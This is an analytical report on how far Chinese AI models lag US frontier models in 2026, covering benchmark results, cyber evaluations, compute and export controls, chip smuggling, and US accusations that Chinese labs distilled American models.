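METR, a US organisation that tests AI agents, measures their "time horizon", or the length of the tasks they can do. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were similar to frontier models from late 2024, which implies a lag of six to nine months. It used older tasks for that comparison, and its newer set of results still had no Chinese model in spring 2026, according to the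 forum writer louismegatron.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

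The institute warned that the narrower gap might not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind, at the level the leading models had reached in February, so its lag did not imply that a Chinese model would match the April models by August.

### Why the answers differ

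Much of the difference between CAISI's results and the developers' comes from private tests. The questions and answers of public benchmarks spread across the internet, and a model trained on them may memorize them, which is called contamination. A developer can also train its model on similar tasks until it is very good at that type of problem. This isn't cheating, but the model's scores can still overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.

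The table gives some support to both explanations. V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 behind on PortBench, which isn't. The gap could be smaller on SWE-Bench Verified partly because strong models score close together near the top of an easy test. Comparing the odds of solving a task largely corrects for that, and GPT-5.5's odds were still only about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified but 4.5 times on PortBench. The two tests also involve different kinds of programming, so contamination may not explain all of the remaining difference.

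CAISI's formula rates a model's capability with a single number, which works well when models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming too. V4 Pro equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but gets less than half of GPT-5.5's score on hacking problems, so its overall rating depends heavily on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI weighted all five equally. A school that wanted a mathematics tutor could reasonably put the lag near zero, while a company that wanted unfamiliar programs rewritten would find it much larger.

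Token budgets particularly affect agent tests. On PortBench, CAISI allowed each model a million weighted tokens, counting output in full and input at a fraction. A model that reasons at length might run out before it finishes. But when UK AISI raised its limit on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the open-weight models matched the same US models as before.

Comparing models at an equal token budget also leaves out price. One run of UK AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A user could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. louismegatron argues that Chinese models can match leading US ones on METR's tasks if the user runs them twice. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 40% chance becomes 64% after two attempts.

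This works when someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded, for example by running a program's tests, and when the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. A model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail the same way every time. Kimi K3 didn't reach the highest level of exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so a few more attempts might not have helped.

Models that US labs haven't released could make the true gap longer. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* starts from an apparent gap of two months, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored Opus 4.6, from February. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the commenter assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. On that basis, the gap between what the labs had built was about six months. Public models matter most to customers,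 but unreleased ones matter more for predicting which country will first automate AI research.

### Whether to trust a US government tester

CAISI isn't a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read the V4 Pro results as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public tests. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. A tester can produce a biased result without rigging anything, simply by looking harder for faults in its set-up when an American model does badly.

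CAISI took several precautions against this. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check the installation. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

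Other organisations' results support CAISI's more than they contradict them. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. Epoch, an independent organisation, gets an average lag of seven months with its own method. The remaining weakness is PortBench, because outsiders can't check whether its tasks happen to suit American models. V4 Pro's lag would probably be smaller without PortBench, but it would be unlikely to shrink to DeepSeek's two months, given the ARC-AGI-2 and hacking results.

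### The models of autumn 2026

Chinese developers released 16 models in September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*). Testers paid the most attention to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which had launched in August. KrASIA reported that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. Its average rank across the projects was 4.50, compared with 2.88 for Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

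GLM-5.3 also improved greatly on cybersecurity tests. Zhipu reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, and 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

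In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, so Zhipu's figure would put GLM-5.3 close to a model that Anthropic had announced in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers agreed that the two models were comparable and reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic benefits if policymakers worry about Chinese competitors, but Zhipu was claiming much the same thing for the opposite reason. These findings were also the first real answer to UK AISI's question about the April jump, since a Chinese company had apparently matched a large part of it in about four months.

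The AI security firm Irregular got a more modest result. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was the best score Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In November, two House of Representatives committees said in a report that nobody could still assume a six-month US lead in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They based this on findings from Anthropic and CAISI, so it isn't independent evidence.

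The strongest public US models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and none of the evaluations above includes them. The nearest comparison is between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot's and Alibaba's charts rank the two differently. They are probably close at command-line work, but Opus 5.5 is a step below Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's range.

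Alibaba and OpenAI both promoted lower costs in November. Xinhua reported that Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor when reasoning at high intensity, and that OpenAI cut its API prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra. An efficient model can do more within a fixed budget, so some of these savings may lead to higher scores on agent tests, but they are weak evidence of which model can solve the hardest problem.

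### Where Chinese models lead or match

Chinese companies lead most clearly in open-weight models. In 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each set a record for open-weight models on at least some official tests. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the largest open model by number of parameters, though parameter count does not measure ability. Chinese companies lead partly because the leading US labs keep their best models closed.

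Web development is another strong field. Kimi K3 took first place in WebDev Arena, where users vote on the websites and small apps that models build. Holding first place across all subjects is harder, and by mid-2026 no Chinese model had done it on Arena's main ranking, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*

In video generation, Chinese companies are at least competitive. On the day ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, MiniMax released H3, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound. Liu relayed MiniMax's claim that H3 costs less than a third as much per second as mainstream models at the same 2K resolution. Neither company's announcement included an independent ranking. The threats from Hollywood studios are some evidence of quality, since studios have little reason to fear clips that couldn't pass for their films, but they don't show whether Seedance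 is better than Google's or other companies' models.

Chinese models also match US ones on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, but these tests are now too easy to separate the best models. A Chinese and a US model that both score 96% could still differ widely on problems that no student has solved.

### Mathematical proofs

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered it alongside Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4 in its review of the month's AI news, but mentioned no comparable Chinese result, though it would have had strong reason to include one.

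The best-known Chinese achievement in AI mathematics is on problems with known answers. In November 2025, DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had done so.

It is hard to tell from the Riemann proof how many months Chinese models are behind. The result depended on Alpöge's guidance and judgement and on how much computing power Anthropic was willing to use, as well as on the model. A Chinese lab with an equally good model might not have tried. But a model can't have seen the answer to an open research problem in training, as it can with a benchmark, because nobody has written the answer down. The lack of a comparable Chinese result therefore fits with the private tests, where US models have their largest lead. It also suggests that public benchmarks,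 on which the two sides are nearly level, overstate how close they are at the hardest work.

### Is the gap narrowing?

| Models tested | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | METR, software tasks | Roughly six to nine months |
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI, cyber | Six to ten months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, overall | About eight months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, all open-weight models | Four months, up from three |
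| June 2026 | CAISI, overall | About six months |
| June 2026 | UK AISI, cyber | Four to seven months |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, exploits | About four months |

The gap in months probably narrowed between 2025 and August 2026. The best evidence comes from UK AISI, because it tested models from both years by similar methods. Epoch's figure for the gap rose, but only by a month, and it covers the period before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

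A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean the models are closer in ability. At 60 points a month on CAISI's scale, a lag of eight months equals 480 points. If US progress sped up to 100 points a month, a lag of five months would equal 500. Results on PortBench suggest that something like this may have happened in software engineering. V4 Pro was 34 percentage points behind the best US model in CAISI's results in May, and GLM-5.2 was 38 behind in July, because the comparison by then included Mythos Preview. Chinese models could therefore have been "falling further behind" in ability, in the words of the forum thread's title, even while the lag in months was shrinking.

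There is little good evidence from after September. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag is a forecast based on export controls and a crackdown on distillation, whose effects would take months to appear in new models. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in December 2026 is four to eight months. The lag is probably shorter in everyday coding and longer in tasks unlike those in any public benchmark.

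## Whether compute explains the gap

Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that compute explains nearly every difference between DeepSeek and the leading US labs. In the leaked transcript, he says DeepSeek has about a twentieth of a US lab's compute and is about two years behind, and that he hopes to cut the lag to between 6 and 12 months.

### Two years or eight months

Two years is far longer than the measured lag. DeepSeek had previewed V4 Pro a month before the meeting, and the US testers at CAISI put that model about eight months behind. By that measure, Liang had already met his target. He may have been thinking of unreleased US models, but the estimate from a forum comment suggests that these add only about four months to the lag.

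His two-year figure makes more sense as a lag in compute. If a leading lab's compute grows about 4.5 times a year, a twentyfold gap equals two years of growth (4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20). Li Guangmi, who moderated a panel of Chinese AI researchers in January, put the growth at about tenfold a year, which would make the gap 16 months. On this reading, DeepSeek had about as much compute in May 2026 as US labs had between mid-2024 and early 2025, yet V4 Pro performed like a US model from August 2025. DeepSeek would then be getting more out of its compute than US labs did with the same amount. Better design could explain part of this. A follower also saves money by knowing which ideas have already worked, and it can learn from the leader's outputs.

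The one-twentieth figure is hard to check. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang put DeepSeek's compute at roughly 20,000 H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Twenty times DeepSeek's total is 400,000, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. The largest US labs probably have well over 400,000, so Liang either underestimated them or was comparing only the compute they use for research.

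His other answers don't fully support the claim about compute either. He said at the same meeting that the main gap in post-training was high-quality data, and that the search for continual learning needs ideas but few chips. If he is right about continual learning, a shortage of compute won't decide who makes the discovery he cares about most.

### What the AGI-Next panel blamed

At AGI-Next, the Zhipu and Tsinghua conference, Li asked his panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said 20% and called that very optimistic. Separate translations by ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs both give that number. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "quite high" but gave no figure.

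The two translations differ on what Zhipu's Tang Jie said about the gap with the US. In ChinaTalk's version he said it "might still be widening", and in Geopolitechs' that it "may not have narrowed". He reasoned that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models is a poor measure of how far behind it is. He offered no measurements, and tests over the following months suggest that the lag shortened.

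Lin said the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, a range that includes Liang's figure of 20. He was at least as concerned about how companies use it. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation, while his own side used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. If a US lab had ten times the compute of a Chinese lab and used half of it for research, while the Chinese lab used a fifth, the US lab would have 25 times as much compute for research.

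Lin also thought that scarcity could help, because it forces a lab to fit its algorithms closely to its hardware. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers (the design behind nearly all large language models) in three years, which is how long a chip takes to develop. He wouldn't commit to an answer. Models were still Transformers three years later, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

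Yao agreed that hardware was an obstacle. He said China has plenty of electricity but too little chip-making capacity, especially lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He also said Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for AI, so many teams look for customers abroad. But he gave the most weight to a shortage of people who will take big risks. Chinese labs can reproduce a proven method such as pre-training within months, he said, but few people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether it will succeed.

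These explanations overlap with compute. Revenue pays for chips, so a lab whose customers pay little can buy fewer chips. Those customers can still use a lot of compute, as Tencent found with WorkBuddy. A shortage of chips can also make researchers cautious. A lab with enough chips for only one large training run a year will probably choose a method it trusts, whatever its culture.

Yao acknowledged that some of the gap came from OpenAI starting this work in 2022, a year before Chinese companies. Tang was hopeful about universities. He recalled that companies once had ten thousand AI chips when a university had one or none, and thought the difference had shrunk to perhaps tenfold. That could give more chips to people who have no customers to serve.

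### Capital spending

The large Chinese firms are closer to their US counterparts in spending than in compute.

| | Capital spending | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion, on AI infrastructure | Plan for 2026, reported in May | $70 billion |
| Alibaba | 118 billion yuan | April to September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | July to September 2026 | $48 billion |
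| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $650 billion | Plans for 2026, as of February | $650 billion |

The three Chinese firms' spending adds up to about $153 billion, so the four US firms outspend them by a little over four to one. The true ratio is probably higher, because the US firms have raised their spending plans since February and Tencent's annual rate is likely to be an overestimate. Tencent spent over six times as much in that quarter as a year earlier.

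A four- or fivefold difference in spending is compatible with a much larger difference in compute. US firms began spending heavily sooner, and data centres last for years. Chinese firms also get less computing power for their money. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If Chinese firms bought only Huawei chips, a fourfold difference in spending would become a roughly 14-fold difference in new compute, which is within Lin's range. In practice, they also buy and rent Nvidia chips.

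### Nvidia chips in China

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China.

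Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

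An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds of the processing power of all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. If the number is right, Beijing's protection of Chinese chipmakers is depriving Chinese labs of a great deal of compute. But the number is uncertain. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, they would have cost $4,000 each, far below the normal price, so most of them must have come from earlier sales or still be unpaid for.

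Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, though they could not freely buy them there. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply such chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are, and that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. In August, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that US officials were mapping these rentals after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

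BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access to GPUs on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same processing performance as the H100.

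Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for US-owned customers. The rule leaves at least one gap, because a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

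Smuggling may supply more compute than Huawei does. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would equal about a million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer. Part of their evidence is that China, which records where imports were made, reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there directly. Some of these are ordinary servers that passed through other countries, but servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

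The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check the total. Liang gave the general point some support when he told investors, against his own interest, that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Supply is now tightening. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related data centres. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and soon returned, but The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported no sign of either government relaxing its position.

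### Chinese chips

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, from the SemiAnalysis estimate | Roughly 1 million or more |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| DeepSeek's total, by Liang's account | About 20,000 |

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide less than 4% as much compute. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100.

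Liang told investors that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, referring to the chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which are much faster than the H100. Epoch AI's figures give a ratio of 6.75 to one for low-precision arithmetic on the B300 and two to one for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, so four is a reasonable middle figure. Liang's claim that Huawei's systems can replace Nvidia's racks is also plausible, because Huawei connects more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, and at four to one, that many Ascend 950s would equal 96 Nvidia chips, more than the 72 in an Nvidia rack. Using more chips takes more floor space and electricity.

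Huawei can't make enough AI chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, the weakness of each chip matters more, because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

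The memory shortage has also affected which tasks the chips suit. About half of Huawei's 2026 output is a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, designed for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating answers. Chinese developers have mostly used domestic chips to run models and foreign ones to train them. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so one slow or faulty part can delay the rest. When serving users, a company can split the work among many small groups of chips.

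Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that it is possible to train a large model without Nvidia hardware, but not that doing so is economical, since a company can make up for weak chips by using more of them for longer. Meituan also has a delivery business to fund the training, and LongCat isn't among the Chinese models that have come closest to the US frontier in official tests.

ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, and that Liang was cautiously optimistic. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the big internet companies got. If each is worth half an H100, they would equal 8,000 H100s. Liang said that he was buying them mainly to support a domestic supply of hardware, and that his competitors needed them more. So although Liang blames compute for nearly everything, he wasn't counting on Huawei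 to fix the problem soon.

### Getting more from each chip

Chinese labs make up for some of the shortage with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 contains enough figures to work out the saving. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

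6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, pre-training would have required 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips finished pre-training in about 54 days, but the larger job would have taken them more than two and a half years.

A factor of 18 overstates the benefit, because a model that used all its parameters every time would probably be better. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a model of that kind and a fairer comparison. V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek used 2.8 million for V3, about an eleventh as many. At $2 per chip-hour, training V3 cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek says in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, where Lin thought the US labs had their greatest advantage.

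Sparse attention saves computation on long texts by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. In the version that DeepSeek introduced with V3.2-Exp in September 2025, a small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance. The model applies full attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the last token needs about a sixtieth as many full comparisons as it would without sparse attention. The overall saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. The model can also miss a detail that the indexer scored too low.

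These methods help a lab with few chips build a good model, but they don't necessarily bring it closer to a lab with many. Google researchers developed the modern form of mixture of experts in 2017, and DeepSeek publishes its own improvements. A US lab with 20 times the compute can adopt the same design and keep its compute advantage. Chinese labs narrow the gap only if their methods are better than the ones US labs keep secret, which nobody outside those labs can check.

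### How to test the explanation

Comparisons within each country show that having more compute isn't enough to put a developer ahead. ByteDance probably has more compute than any other Chinese developer, yet Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have made the Chinese models that did best in official tests. Meta is one of the four biggest US spenders, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Compute could still be necessary, as every lab that has held the overall lead since 2023 has had more of it than DeepSeek.

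The new US rule will provide better evidence. If compute is decisive, Chinese companies that lose rented chips in February should fall further behind on private tests, probably with models from the second half of 2027. The US is also trying to stop distillation, so a wider gap wouldn't by itself show which measure had caused it. Comparing companies that depended on rented chips with those that didn't would help, since the distillation measures affect both.

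An increase in compute would test Liang's explanation as well as a decrease would. DeepSeek raised over 150 billion yuan in 2026 and can now afford far more computing power than 20,000 H100s provide, if it can find the chips. If Liang's explanation is right, DeepSeek's lag will then shrink. If it doesn't, the data problems he described, or the shortage of risk-takers Yao described, would become more convincing explanations. Beijing could provide an even cleaner test by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong, because they would add compute without adding researchers or training data.

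A breakthrough in continual learning at a lab with few chips would weaken the case that compute explains the gap. It would show that a lab can reach the next stage first despite a shortage of chips, although a competitor with more chips might still make better use of the discovery.

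## How much Chinese models owe to US models

Three US security agencies say that six Chinese companies have made distillation the core of how they develop AI. In distillation, a lab sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. This lets a lab that is short of chips use another company's chips for part of the work.

### What a student learns from a teacher

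RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* separates today's meaning of "distillation" from the original, narrower one. In the original method, from 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 5% as the capital of Australia, the student learns from both numbers. API customers don't normally see all these probabilities, so they train the student to predict the teacher's written answer, one token at a time.

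Learning from a teacher model costs less than discovering the same ability because the student needs less trial and error. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning would need about that many attempts to find one success to strengthen. A teacher that solves half of these problems supplies about one worked solution for every two questions, and the student learns from every step of it. The student's developers also avoid paying for the research behind the teacher, including the ideas that failed.

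DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, which produced some of the best public evidence of what distillation transfers from one model to another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
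| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. A worked solution shows a method that the student can reuse on similar problems. Science questions also depend on facts, and a small model has less room to store them. The AIME scores show that harder reasoning suffers too.

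Size is less of a limit for a model as large as Kimi K3, but distillation has other limits. A student can't learn from answers that the teacher refuses to give. Long tasks are also difficult because the teacher's examples cover only situations that the teacher reached. The student's own mistakes can lead it into other situations, so it also has to train on its own attempts.

### The accusations

| Date | Accuser | Accused |
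|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| April 2026 | White House | Chinese developers in general |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba |
| 22 July 2026 | White House adviser Michael Kratsios | Moonshot |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi |

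OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its models' reasoning, which was hidden from customers, and using it to train R1. DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. The company said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included some of those models' answers.

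Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. It reported over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, all through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the exchanges through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic benefits if the government restricts its competitors, but its claims are specific and name the companies.

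In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, estimated how much data the exchanges yielded. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 used about 20 billion in a similar stage of training. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. "Negligible" may be too strong, because at the top of his range DeepSeek would have had almost 4 billion tokens, about what Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1. However, DeepSeek also used Claude for other tasks, such as grading answers.

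In its June letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If each exchange were as long as Lambert assumed, these would total at least 1.5 trillion tokens, 75 times the size of the Olmo dataset. Either the exchanges were much shorter than that, or Alibaba used many of them for something other than training examples.

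In a joint advisory (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the broadest claim, that distillation was the core of the six companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They also said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They inferred distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

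The advisory also contains mistakes. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.1, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes don't show that either company is innocent, but they make the agencies' strongest claim harder to accept without evidence.

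Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence of distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong later used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate agents. These papers establish that distillation happens, but they don't describe the training of a flagship model.

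### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said US companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, but said she hadn't read the reports in question.

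The companies have said much less. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters, or to Global Times when the June letter became public (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who responded to Kratsios's claim that Kimi K3 had learned from Claude Fable 5 by joking that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. Fable 5 was already in a web-development ranking in June, so the interval was probably closer to a month. A month is still far too short to pre-train a model, but a lab can add another model's answers during post-training.

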